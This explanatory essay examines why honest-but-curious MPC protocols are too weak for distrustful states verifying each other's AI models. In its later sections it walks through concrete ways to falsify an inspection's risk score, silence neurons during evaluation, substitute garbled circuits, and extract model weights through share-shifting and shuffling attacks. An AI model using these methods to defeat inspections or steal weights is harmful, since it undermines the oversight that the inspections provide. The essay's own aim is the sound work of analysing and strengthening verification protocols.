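# Why honest-but-curious security is not enough for AI verification between distrustful states

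## What do "honest-but-curious" and "malicious" mean when two states check each other?

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography whose protocols let several parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the agreed output. Two states that do not trust each other could use such a protocol to check facts about each other's AI systems, such as how dangerous a model is, without revealing the secret information used to compute the answer.

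The security proof of an MPC protocol relies on an assumption about how badly the parties may behave. Many of the efficient protocols assume *semi-honest* parties (also called honest-but-curious, or passive). A semi-honest party follows every instruction of the protocol but studies the messages it receives to learn whatever else it can. A *malicious* party may deviate in any way, including by lying, altering messages or stopping early. States check each other because neither takes the other's word, so a protocol that assumes both will follow its instructions fits that purpose poorly.

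Secure multi-party computation (MPC) dates from 1982, when Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing anything more about their wealth. Yao then generalised the problem to any function of several people's private values. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) says that he presented his solution, now known as garbled circuits, in talks over the next few years but never formally published it. MPC remained mostly theoretical for two decades. Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose implementation (2004), took over seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each. According to the textbook, MPC has since become more than 100,000 times faster.

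In 1987, *How to Play any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, introduced the "passive", or semi-honest, adversary as a new notion alongside the more familiar malicious one. Their example is a voter who accepts an election's result and doesn't tamper with the count, but would like to know how the neighbours voted. In an inspection between rival states, the count is what the inspected side would most like to change. They solved the passive case first and used it to build protocols that withstand malicious parties, so the semi-honest adversary entered the literature at least partly as an intermediate step. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare teach the subject in the same order.

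### A model, a set of questions and a score

Suppose state A, the inspected state, has trained a model and keeps its weights secret. State B, the inspecting state, has written questions that test for dangerous abilities, and keeps them secret so that A can't train the model on them. The two states agree on a function that runs the model on the questions and turns the answers into a risk score from 0 to 100. Both should learn only the score.

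Evans and colleagues describe a closely related commercial case, called oblivious model inference, in which a client sends a query to a server that holds a trained model and gets back a prediction. The server does not see the query, and the client does not see the model. But a company selling predictions usually wants them to be right, while State A may badly want the score to be wrong.

Two things can go wrong. B may accept a false score, say 17 for a model that scores 37. Or a secret may leak, either the weights to B or the questions to A. A protocol can prevent one of these failures and still permit the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

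### Splitting a number into shares

Many MPC protocols compute on *secret shares*, random-looking pieces of a value that reveal it only when somebody combines them. In additive sharing, the shares add up to the value under modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, here 101, at every step. The score 37 can be split by giving A a random number from 0 to 100 and giving B the number that brings the total to 37. If A's share is 80, B's must be 58, because 80 + 58 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 37.

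A learns nothing about the score from its share, 80. B's share would be 21 if the score were 0 and 19 if it were 99. Each of the 101 possible scores fits exactly one value of B's share, and A has no reason to prefer any of them. Likewise, B learns nothing about the score from its share, 58.

The states can add shared numbers without exchanging a message. Suppose a second score, 20, is split into the shares 70 for A and 51 for B. A adds its two shares, 80 + 70 = 150, and subtracts 101 to get 49. B does the same with 58 + 51 = 109 and gets 8. The results add up to 57, which is the sum of the two scores, 37 and 20, but neither state has seen either score or their sum.

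Multiplication is harder because the states have to communicate. If one secret is split as *a*₁ + *a*₂ and the other as *b*₁ + *b*₂, with A holding the pieces numbered 1 and B the pieces numbered 2, the product contains the terms *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁. Each of these combines a number that only A knows with a number that only B knows. The same difference between addition and multiplication appears when the secrets are single bits. In the 1987 protocol, as Evans and colleagues explain it, an XOR gate (addition modulo 2) needs no communication, while every AND gate (multiplication) needs a round of *oblivious transfer*, in which one party offers several messages and the other reads exactly one of them without the sender finding out which.

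Some steps in a neural network are easy to do with this kind of arithmetic, and others are hard. A *linear* layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the weights were public, each state could do this on its own shares. In the example the weights are secret, so the states must exchange messages, but additive shares still suit the layer well because it uses only additions and multiplications.

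A *non-linear* layer applies a function that no combination of fixed multiples and sums can reproduce. The simplest common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The two states can't compute it by each applying it to their own share, because whether a number is negative depends on both shares. Suppose the remainders 51 to 100 stand for the negative numbers −50 to −1, as they often do in protocols. The value 37 is positive, so ReLU should leave it unchanged. But A's share of 80 now stands for −21 and B's share of 58 for −43, so if each state applied ReLU to its own share, both would get zero, and the shares would add up to zero instead of 37.

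Protocols therefore often switch methods at the non-linear layers, for example to Yao's garbled circuits. One party encrypts the truth table of every logic gate in the comparison. The other receives keys that open only one row of each table, so it can evaluate the circuit without learning what the intermediate values mean.

### Security as a comparison with a trusted third party

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an *ideal functionality*, an imagined third party that nobody can corrupt. A sends it the weights, B sends it the questions, and it computes the score and returns it to both. A protocol is secure if attackers can do no more in it than they could in that imagined arrangement. Evans and colleagues reject the alternative of listing everything that must not happen, such as leaked weights or impossible scores, because nobody can tell when such a list is complete.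 The semi-honest and malicious definitions both use this comparison but consider different attackers.

For semi-honest parties the formal version is short. Call the weights *W*, the questions *Q* and the score *f*(*W*, *Q*). A's *view* of a run consists of *W*, the random numbers A drew and every message that A received. The definition requires an efficient algorithm, the *simulator*, that takes only *W* and the score and produces a fake view which nobody can tell from a real one:

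Sim_A(*W*, *f*(*W*, *Q*)) ≈ view_A(*W*, *Q*)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two distributions with more than a negligible advantage. If A could have written the whole transcript itself, knowing only its weights and the score, then A learns nothing more from the real transcript. A second simulator must do the same for B, from *Q* and the score. The definition also requires correctness, which means that when both states follow the protocol, the output equals *f*(*W*, *Q*) except with negligible probability. If the function itself involves chance, the definition has to compare each view jointly with the outputs, but a deterministic score does not need this.

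The last step of the example shows how such a proof works. A holds the share 80 and B holds 58, and each sends its share to the other to reveal the score. A's view of this step is the pair (80, 58). The simulator is given the score, 37. It draws a random number *r* as A's share and computes 37 − *r* as B's message; if *r* is 80, the message is 58. The simulated pairs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the same argument applies to B. The proof correctly shows that the step is secure against semi-honest parties.

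Now suppose A sends 60 instead of 80. B computes 60 + 58 = 118, which leaves 17, and accepts 17 as the score. A still receives 58, so it knows the true score is 37. B cannot detect the switch, because 60 is as plausible a share as 80.

The proof does not cover this case. Both sides of the ≈ sign describe runs in which A and B follow the instructions, so the definition covers every possible *W* and *Q* but no run in which A sends 60. Adding such runs to the definition would not be enough, because A's view while it cheats still consists of its own share and the message 58, and the old simulator reproduces that view perfectly. The cheating changes B's output, which is not part of A's view. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on these proofs, makes the general point that a requirement on the adversary's view alone cannot express that the adversary must not distort the result.

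A secret can also leak unnoticed. In basic oblivious transfer, A holds two secret bits and B may read one of them. In a classic protocol, A publishes a scrambling function that only A can reverse. B picks a random number, scrambles it and puts the result in the slot for the bit it wants. In the other slot, B puts a random value whose unscrambled form it does not know. A unscrambles both values, uses each to mask the bit in that slot, and sends back the two masked bits. B knows only the mask on the bit it wanted, so it can read only that bit.

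But the second mask stays unknown to B only if B follows the protocol. If B picks two numbers itself and scrambles both, it can read both bits, and A sees two random-looking values either way. Goldreich and colleagues pointed out this weakness when they presented their version of the protocol. Lindell uses the same attack to show that semi-honest security "guarantees nothing" once a party stops behaving completely honestly. According to Lindell, a party may be able to break some natural protocols completely just by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way, without forging a message.

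Even if the honest side suspects a problem, it may not be able to do much about it. Pankova (2017) notes in *Efficient Multiparty Computation Secure against Covert and Active Adversaries* that passively secure protocols generally do not try to detect cheating, and that the other parties probably cannot identify the cheater. If the parties are two states, each could then blame the other.

The semi-honest assumption suits verification poorly, perhaps most plainly because it makes the ordinary tools of verification unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof is meant to convince a sceptic that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Among semi-honest parties, Lindell observes, the prover can simply say that the statement is true, since a semi-honest prover does not lie. A commitment is meant to bind a party to a value that it will reveal later, but a semi-honest party can keep the value to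 itself and send nothing until then. By this standard, A's public statement about its own training runs would count as a secure proof. Joint computation on inputs that neither side will show remains difficult even under this assumption, so achieving it is a real accomplishment, but it is all that a semi-honest proof for a model-evaluation protocol establishes.

### The malicious definition

To cover parties who deviate, the definition has to include every strategy an attacker might use, and it has to include what the honest side ends up believing. Suppose that A is the malicious party. Lindell's version of the ideal arrangement then runs as follows:

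1. B sends its questions to the trusted third party. A sends its weights, or some other input of the same length, or quits.
2. The third party computes the score from whatever it has received and gives it to A first.
3. A tells the third party to continue or to abort. B then receives the same score, or a notice that A has aborted.

In the real world A may follow any efficient strategy against the actual protocol. Record two things at the end, whatever A outputs and whatever B outputs. The protocol is secure if for *every* real attacker there is an attacker in the ideal arrangement who produces an indistinguishable pair:

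{IDEAL: A's output, B's output} ≈ {REAL: A's output, B's output}

The protocol is insecure by this definition because the trick with the 60 achieves something that no attacker could achieve against the third party. The trick makes B's score come out 20 below the true one, modulo 101, whatever questions B has chosen. To get the same effect in the ideal arrangement, A would have to submit, without having seen the questions, a substitute model that scores exactly 20 less than the real one on every possible set of questions. In general, no such model exists.

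The definition implies several protections without listing them. A learns nothing about *Q* beyond the score, because the third party sends it nothing else. A also cannot fit its input to B's questions, because it has to submit the input before it learns anything about them. Correctness has a slightly unusual meaning here. A malicious party has no "true" input in the protocol, so the proof derives an input from the party's behaviour and checks the result against it. The definition therefore allows A to submit the wrong model.

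Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) describes a third kind of party between honest-but-curious and malicious, the *covert* adversary, which deviates from the protocol only when its risk of getting caught is low enough.

### Why two states have no honest majority

The 1987 theorem guarantees security against any number of passive adversaries, but against malicious ones only if they are fewer than half of the parties, a condition called an *honest majority*. Five hospitals that pool their records can meet this condition even if two of them cheat. With two states, it requires that neither be malicious. An honest-majority protocol run only by A and B therefore protects each state only as long as the other behaves, and whether the other behaves is what they set out to check.

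Some protocols work without an honest majority, but their guarantee is slightly weaker. Whenever two parties exchange messages, one of them learns the result first and can refuse to send the last message. Lindell notes that no protocol can prevent this in general, and steps 2 and 3 of the ideal arrangement allow for it. Under this guarantee, called *security with abort*, a cheater cannot make the other side accept a wrong result but can stop it from getting one. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's short summary of their theorem, describes this as the only additional damage and adds that the others detect who suspended the run. So B might not get a score, but it would know that A had stopped the run.

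The states could also bring in a third party to do part of the computing. This was done in an auction of Danish sugar beet contracts, which Evans and colleagues call the first commercial application of MPC. Danisco (the only company in Denmark that processed the beets), the farmers' association and a team of researchers ran the computation together. The organisers chose to have three parties partly because it suited the situation and partly because it let them use efficient secret-sharing tools. If A and B invited a neutral state to play the researchers' part, they would have an honest majority as long as no more than one of the three was corrupt. But in the model of Goldreich and colleagues, corrupt parties can cooperate undetected, and two of the three would be a majority. Both A and B would have a motive to recruit the neutral state, and neither could easily tell whether the other had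 succeeded.

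## Why do protocol designers assume honest-but-curious parties, and do their reasons hold for states?

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to defend against malicious parties, so designers who assume semi-honest ones do so by choice, usually for speed. According to the documentation of MP-SPDZ, a software suite that turns ordinary programs into MPC protocols, lower security requirements generally allow more efficient protocols. In *CRISP*, a 2026 paper on private inference (another name for oblivious model inference), Fang, Zheng and Gu report that the vast majority of two-party work assumes both sides are semi-honest because secure computation is so resource-intensive.

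Private inference is slow even when the parties are assumed to be honest but curious. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, survey protocols for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. They cite a baseline that takes over 50 seconds in total, with more than 85% of that time spent in the non-linear layers. Designers who are struggling to reduce that time are reluctant to add a check to every step.

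Speed explains why designers would like the assumption to be true, but it doesn't make State A any more likely to follow the protocol. States can also wait longer than chatbot users, who want answers in seconds. Two states that inspect a model a few times a year could let the computation run for days. An inspection could still require too much computation to be practical, but the states would then have to look for a more efficient method that works against cheats, or do without the answer.

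### Trust, reputation and contracts

Other reasons concern how the parties behave. Li and colleagues write that designers typically use the semi-honest model where the parties have a "foundational level of trust". Hospitals that want to pool patient records, for example, would probably send each other the files if privacy law allowed it, and they all want the study to come out right. They use MPC to get past a legal obstacle, whereas rival states would need it because they suspect each other.

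Li and colleagues also play down the consequences of misplaced trust. They write that a party that deviates, for example by refusing to transmit data, can prevent the inference from finishing, but that privacy "can still be guaranteed". That is true of a refusal, which is about the mildest deviation possible, but not of deviations in general. A party that cheats by preparing both slots in an oblivious transfer keeps sending messages on time and reads a secret it should not have.

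A more specific argument relies on reputation. Fang and colleagues assume a malicious client but a semi-honest server, for a reason they credit to MUSE, an earlier protocol. Clients come from many places, and some will be attackers. Companies that host models are semi-honest "due to reputational constraints", since customers will leave a company they catch cheating.

In an inspection, the inspected state, A, takes the server's place because it holds the weights. If the states used one of these protocols unchanged, it would protect A's weights against a dishonest B but would not protect B against a dishonest A. The security proof would depend on A's honesty, even though A has the strongest motive to falsify the result.

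States care about their reputations, since a state known for cheating will find it harder to get the next agreement. But reputation restrains only those who expect others to find out. A hosting company has reason to expect this, because its thousands of customers can compare answers and its employees can leave and talk to journalists. State A has less reason to, because the people who run its side of an inspection work under secrecy laws, on machines that B can't examine, and B may be the only customer.

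Contracts and courts also deter companies that compute together from cheating. The companies can agree on penalties, let auditors read the code, and sue, and a judge can order a company to hand over its records. No court has that power over two states unless both accept its jurisdiction, and a state that has falsified a computation has a strong reason to refuse.

Each state also controls what its own computers do. Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions* presents this as an advantage of MPC, because the protocol is public and each participant can write its own software, so it doesn't have to trust the others. Writing its own software protects a state from back doors in another's, but it also means other states can't tell whether that software follows the protocol.

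### Stolen records

One justification does hold for states. A party may follow the protocol faithfully and later lose its records to a hacker, a spy or a disgruntled employee.

Suppose B runs the protocol honestly and stores its questions, its random numbers and every message from A, and a year later a third state copies B's disks. By the semi-honest definition, a simulator could have produced an indistinguishable record from the questions and the score alone. The thief learns nothing about A's weights beyond what the questions and the score already reveal, so A does not have to rely on B's computer security to protect the model. States steal from each other often enough for this to be valuable. But if the proof assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, the stored messages are safe only while that problem stays hard.

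The guarantee also depends on when an intruder gets in. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) describes an adversary who may want to read a participant's internal state or even take control of the participant. An intruder who gets into B's computers before the run can change the messages they send. B would then count as malicious in the protocol, even though its government was honest. So even two states that trusted each other completely would have a use for malicious security.

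### Satellites that must not collide

The closest precedent for MPC between states concerns satellite collisions. In February 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a Russian one, Cosmos 2251, collided and were destroyed. Ground observations had suggested that they would miss each other. Operators have much better data on their own satellites, but companies hide it from competitors, and governments worry that disclosing it would weaken national security.

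*Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing*, a 2014 RAND report by Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi, explored MPC as a way for satellite operators to compute the risk of a collision without showing each other their orbits. Existing services required operators to trust a company or the US military with their data, and some refused. The report's main research question was whether the protocols could be made fast enough.

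*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presents a two-party protocol that takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The paper describes a setting with no honest majority, in which the players are "not assumed to be semi-honest", but its security proof assumes that they are. It also shows how to enforce honest behaviour by adding message authentication codes (MACs), tags that let a party detect a changed value. Two rival governments would need the version with MACs, but the proof covers only the version without them.

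Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, ran the collision analysis on Sharemind, a system from the Estonian company Cybernetica that splits the data among three servers. Its protocols are secure if at most one server is corrupt and that server is honest-but-curious. Sharemind's designers chose this model for efficiency and for organisations that want to analyse data together but cannot share it because of data-protection rules. The designers acknowledged that a single server could make the result wrong by sending arbitrary messages, although it could not extract the inputs without help from another server.

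The marketing goes well beyond this modest guarantee. Cybernetica's *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories* has a section headed "Sharemind helps achieve trust among nation states". Varkel explains that ShareSat, a current project of Cybernetica and the European Space Agency, uses Sharemind with the same passive model. In *Decade of Advancement*, Valdma and Veskus (2025) name government bodies among the groups whose separate systems make space traffic hard to manage. They present ShareSat as a way for space agencies and companies to work together confidentially.

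SUNFISH's *Secure Multiparty Computation (SMC)*, the documentation of a software platform that includes Sharemind, recommends choosing government organisations from different jurisdictions, or peers who are themselves interested in a correct outcome, to run the three servers. Interest in a correct outcome is probably the best argument for using the semi-honest model to estimate satellite collision risks, because an operator that falsifies an estimate puts its own satellite at risk. But this argument covers only the correctness of the result. A state might deviate from the protocol to learn the path of a rival's spy satellite and still want the collision estimate to be right.

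In an AI inspection, one side does not even want a correct result. The satellite projects are therefore weak evidence that states can use semi-honest protocols to check each other, even if the projects work as planned.

In *The Final Security Frontier*, a 2026 paper on satellites that manoeuvre close to one another, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues match the model to the partner more carefully. They mention two nations that cooperate on a mission, as on the International Space Station, but want to hide their satellites' designs. They consider the semi-honest model appropriate for partners with a common goal. They call the malicious model "necessary" when the organisations are untrustworthy or uncooperative and an attack on the computation itself should be expected.

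Brandon and colleagues then measured both kinds of protocol on small, radiation-tolerant computers linked at 10 megabits per second. Two-party collision avoidance took 7.38 seconds with the fastest semi-honest protocol. The fastest maliciously secure protocol took 965 seconds, about 130 times as long, and sent about 200 times as much data. A satellite has at most about five minutes for the calculation. They conclude that, without an honest majority, MPC would for now be useful in space mainly in the semi-honest setting. Two operators who distrust each other therefore need malicious security, but the protocols that provide it are still too slow for them. States that inspect an AI model don't have a five-minute deadline, which is one reason not to copy the satellite engineers' compromise.

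### Would the fear of getting caught keep states honest?

A better defence of the assumption is that even an untrustworthy state has reason to follow the protocol. A state signs an agreement voluntarily because the other side's restraint is worth more to it than its own freedom, and it enjoys that restraint only while the agreement lasts. If B catches A cheating, A loses the agreement, B starts racing, and other states will hesitate to deal with A.

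Inspections also happen repeatedly. If each false run carried an independent 1% risk of discovery, a state that cheated 200 times would have about an 87% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). B has other sources of evidence too, such as spies, satellites and defectors. On this view a state is at worst a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's sense, and if it fears detection enough, it will follow the instructions just as a semi-honest one does.

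Much of this seems right, and states keep many agreements for roughly these reasons. But a state can want an agreement to last and still break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. It signed the convention in 1972 and was one of the three depositary governments, which formally look after the treaty. It then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The convention had no routine inspections, and a state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

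In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson and colleagues later investigated on site and identified at least 66 deaths (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, *Science*, 1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military microbiology facility, and the investigators concluded that an aerosol had escaped from it. Russia admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992, it confirmed that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed a testing facility.

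The Soviet government had a motive to preserve the convention while violating it, since the convention still bound the other parties. A state that secretly violates a treaty gets the benefits of both the agreement and the forbidden activity for as long as the violation stays secret. The case shows that signing a treaty, and even helping to look after it, is poor evidence of compliance, though it does not prove that a state would cheat in an AI inspection.

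So the defence depends on detection. Let *G* be what A gains from an undetected deviation, *L* what it loses if B finds out, and *p* the probability that B does. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*

If A would lose 99 times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected, a 1% chance of detection is enough to reduce its expected gain to zero. But if there is no chance of detection, A's expected loss is zero, however large a penalty B threatens.

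A semi-honest proof gives no lower bound on *p*. In the earlier example, B had no chance of noticing that A had sent 60 instead of 80. Repeating the protocol 200 times wouldn't help, because the chance of detection would be zero every time. Some semi-honest protocols happen to crash or print nonsense when a party misbehaves, but B can't rely on that as a deterrent, because A can test for it in advance on its own computers. Under malicious security, a departure from the protocol "will at least be detected", according to the MP-SPDZ documentation.

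B still has its other sources. If A's model scores 17 in the inspection and later does things in public that only a far more dangerous model could do, B will notice. But the deterrent then comes entirely from B's intelligence services, and B presumably wanted an inspection because those services could not answer the question alone. Their findings can also be slow to arrive and open to dispute. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

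Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that deterrence, assurance and arms control all depend on credible information. The deterrence argument therefore supports requiring a protocol that detects cheating, and cryptographers treat detection as something a designer has to add. UaESMC's *Advances in Secure Multiparty Protocols* (2014), a report from a European research project whose authors include Kamm and Willemson, describes how to convert semi-honest protocols so that the parties discover any misbehaviour after the run. That would be enough to deter a covert adversary, but the conversion works only if a majority of the participants are honest, which A and B can't assume when they are the only participants.

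## What can a state gain by departing from an honest-but-curious protocol?

State A would most like to get a lower score and see State B's secret questions, and State B would most like to copy State A's weights. If the protocol is secure only against honest-but-curious parties, each state can try to get what it wants by changing a few numbers on its own computers.

### A lower score

In the running example, A changed a true score of 37 to 17 by sending the share 60 instead of 80. If the treaty restricts every model that scores above 25, A's model avoids the restriction.

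The trick lowers any score by 20, so A does not need to know the true score. A does risk subtracting too much. A true score of 12 would come out as 93, because 12 − 20 = −8 and the remainders wrap around. But A has presumably tested its own model and knows roughly what score to expect.

A can also remove the guesswork by waiting for B's message. Once A has B's share, 58, it can work out the score each reply would produce. Replying with 60 gives 17, and replying with 48 gives 5. The semi-honest proof is valid whichever state sends first, so it does not rule out A going last.

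Cheating is easier still if the protocol reveals only a pass or a fail. The result is then a single bit, secret-shared between the states, and either state can reverse it by flipping its own share. If A knows that its model would fail, it can flip its share so that the model passes. Message authentication codes would expose such changes, but a protocol can be proven secure against semi-honest parties without them.

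### Errors in the middle of the computation

Protecting only the last message, for example by making both states seal their shares before either opens them, would not be enough. The states also hold shares of the intermediate values, and A can add an error to any of them.

Genkin, Ishai and colleagues (2015) showed in *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* that in several simple protocols, however a party deviates, the effect is the same as adding numbers of its choice to the values that pass from one step of the calculation to the next. The party has to choose those numbers without seeing the values. The result covers protocols that need an honest majority and variants of the 1987 protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that don't, which are more relevant to two states.

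A doesn't know the network's hidden values, so it can't set one to zero by subtracting exactly that value. But if the value is about to pass through a ReLU, A can get a zero by subtracting any large enough number. For example, if a neuron (one of the hidden values) is 6 before the ReLU and A subtracts 40 from its share, the value becomes −34, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The same shift turns any value from −10 to 40 into zero.

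A has the weights, so it can find out in advance which neurons the dangerous answers depend on and silence those neurons during the inspection. The computation then produces the answers of a weaker model than the one A entered. Having A commit to the true weights beforehand would not help B, because A leaves the weights unchanged and alters only what the protocol calculates from them.

Genkin and colleagues write that the security of protocols designed to resist only passive attacks "may break down completely" when a party cheats actively. Their result assumes that the oblivious transfers inside the protocol are safe. In the basic oblivious transfer, a party that prepares both slots can read both secrets, so a cheating party can do more than add errors.

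Garbled circuits fail in a different way, because the state that evaluates the circuit cannot see what the gates do. Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, point out that a malicious builder can encrypt a different function from the one the parties agreed on. If A is the builder, it could make a circuit that always returns 17, or one that returns 17 if a certain bit of B's questions is 0 and 18 if it is 1. Both states learn the score, so with the second circuit A would pass and also learn that bit.

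Some designers of model checks plan for a dishonest model holder. *VerifyML* (2022), for example, describes a private check of whether a model is fair, and assumes the holder may try to obstruct the check.

### A higher score

B may want a false result too, such as a score above 25 that would oblige A to withdraw its model. B can send 78 instead of 58, and A will compute 80 + 78 = 158 and read 57. If A expected something near 37, it will suspect that B cheated, but it can't prove it, because B can insist that its share was always 78.

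B might also raise the score through its choice of queries. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, report that a client can manipulate a model's output with 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. The client in their experiments makes small changes to its own picture, watches how the model's scores respond and keeps the changes that help. They present this as an attack by a malicious client on semi-honest protocols, but the client never alters a protocol message, so one who followed every instruction could do the same.

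The detailed results also show a smaller gap than the headline figure. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the new attack took about 200 queries on average to steer the model to a chosen wrong label, compared with about 300 for the older attacks. It succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for the older attacks. When any wrong label would do, the new and older attacks needed nearly the same number of queries. The network was small, with three convolution blocks and two further layers.

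*RobPI* is therefore weak evidence about what a state gains by breaking a protocol. It is better evidence of a problem with secret questions, which B can tune until the model misbehaves without A being able to tell.

### Reading the weights

Fang and colleagues took their argument about reputation from *Muse*, a 2021 paper by Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues. *Muse* also contains the best-known attack on semi-honest protocols for private inference, and uses it against many of the leading designs. The attacker is the client, which would be B in an inspection.

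An ordinary customer of an AI company sends a question and gets an answer. Working out the model's weights from many of these questions and answers is called black-box extraction, and it is difficult mainly because of the non-linear layers. A ReLU, for example, turns both −6 and −60 into 0. Without these layers, the network would be a system of linear equations that anyone with enough questions and answers could solve.

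In a secure protocol, the two parties evaluate the network layer by layer, and after each layer the customer holds a share that it can change. The ordinary service does not give the customer this opportunity.

Take a network with a single weight, *w* = −3, followed by a ReLU. B enters *x* = 2. The product is −6, the ReLU turns it into 0, and B learns only that the weight is not positive. If B cheats, the run goes like this:

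1. The states hold shares of −6, which is 95 in arithmetic modulo 101. Say A has 40 and B has 55.
2. B adds 10 to its share and enters 65 into the ReLU step. The shares now add up to 105, which leaves 4.
3. The ReLU leaves 4 as it is, because it is positive. The states receive new shares of it, say 90 for A and 15 for B.
4. B subtracts the 10 again, which turns its share into 5. The shares add up to 95, or −6.

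When the states reveal the output, B reads −6, divides by 2 and has the weight. In general,

ReLU(*y* + δ) − δ = *y*

whenever *y* + δ is positive. B has to choose a δ that is large enough, but it doesn't need to know *y*. The ReLU no longer has any effect, and the network has become linear.

A does not notice the shift, because its own shares look random with or without it. Chen and Fan (2022) explain in *SEEK* that the encryption that hides the client's data from the server also hides the shift. The cryptography that protects B's questions therefore makes A's weights easier to steal than they would be from an ordinary online service.

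With a second layer, B has to find each weight separately. If the second weight is 5, the linear version of the network turns the input 2 into −30, which gives B only the product of the two weights, −15. But B can push the first ReLU's input far below zero, so that its output is 0, and then add 1 to its share of that output. The second layer then receives 1 and returns its weight, 5. Chen and Fan use this kind of control to examine each layer separately, so their attack doesn't depend on the network's depth.

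### How many queries the theft takes

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box extraction attack known at the time. In *MUSE*, the slides of the conference talk, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues put the lower figure at 24. They also say that their attack recovers the weights exactly, while the black-box attack approximates them, and that they tested it on networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times as many parameters than those used for the black-box attack. Chen and Fan's comparison shows a much smaller difference in depth, with 10 layers for MUSE and 4 for the earlier attack.

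The MUSE attack requires the model to return a score for every possible label, because each score gives the attacker another equation. By Chen and Fan's count, the attack then takes less than one query per parameter.

The paper's own attack works even if the model returns only a label, such as "cat". B first looks for a tie, a set of inputs for which the top two labels score exactly the same. It then shifts a hidden value before the ReLU and checks whether the tie holds. If the hidden value is −6, adding 5 gives −1, so the ReLU still returns 0 and the tie holds. Adding 7 gives 1, so the ReLU returns 1 and the tie breaks. B finds the −6 by narrowing down the shift at which the tie breaks. For a positive value, B subtracts a number before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards, and the tie holds until the subtraction takes the value below zero. Once B knows enough hidden values, it can work out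 the weights with simple equations. In an inspection that returned only a pass or a fail, B could probably use the pass mark in place of the tie.

Chen and Fan tested this on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11.7 million parameters. They recovered the weights with an average error of about 0.004%. This took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, which amounts to about 536 million queries for the whole network.

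An inspection can give B far fewer than that. A score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information (log₂ 101). In the protocols that Genkin and colleagues analysed, a cheat can only add errors, so B can learn about the weights only through the score. At 8 bits per weight, B would need at least 14 million scores to copy even ResNet-18. If each inspection combines all the questions into one score, B cannot steal a large model this way. B learns much more if it sees the answer to every question so that it can grade them itself, and more still if it sees the probabilities behind each word.

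B may also need only a few weights. If it suspects that A's model is a copy of one stolen from B, a handful of matching weights would confirm it.

Both teams attacked convolutional networks, the type used for images, rather than language models. ResNet-18 is thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot, and transformers tend to use smoother functions than ReLU. Chen and Fan argue that their method extends to functions that are straight over only part of their range, because the attacker can shift values into that part. The method would plausibly cover GELU, a common choice in transformers, which is almost straight for large positive inputs. It is less clear whether the method would cover softmax and layer normalisation, which combine many values at once.

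The attack also requires a protocol that gives B intermediate shares. Chen and Fan note that the attack fails if the parties put the entire network into one garbled circuit, or if the server does all the computation on encrypted data without going back to the client. MUSE keeps the layer-by-layer design and blocks the attack by checking the client's messages, which makes it slower.

### Designs that reveal more than the score

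The closest evidence on language models comes from protocols that run tens of times faster because the client computes the slow non-linear layers on some of the hidden values, unencrypted. The server shuffles these values first to protect the weights. A hundred values can be in any of about 10¹⁵⁷ orders, and the designers assumed that a client could not use the shuffled values.

In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got around the shuffling by sending the same prompt thousands of times. The protocol puts the hidden values in a different order each run, but its random rounding errors change them by only a few millionths. The attacker can therefore match each number to the closest one in another run and put all the runs in the same order. The attacker then has the inputs and outputs of every linear layer and can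 solve for the weights. The recovered weights are also in a scrambled order, but the scrambling is consistent from layer to layer, so the copy works like the original.

The attack took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, and nearly 50,000 for GPT-2, at an estimated cost of about a dollar. The copies at first predicted text much worse than the originals, but after at most six minutes of further training, the GPT-2 copy had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.15, compared with 21.11 for the original. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li, Wang and colleagues say the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow.

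The client in this attack follows every instruction. Li, Wang and colleagues remark that the attack would be trivial if the client could also manipulate the hidden values. Even without that manipulation, the attack would suit an inspecting state, because A cannot see B's questions and so would not notice that 50,000 of them were the same.

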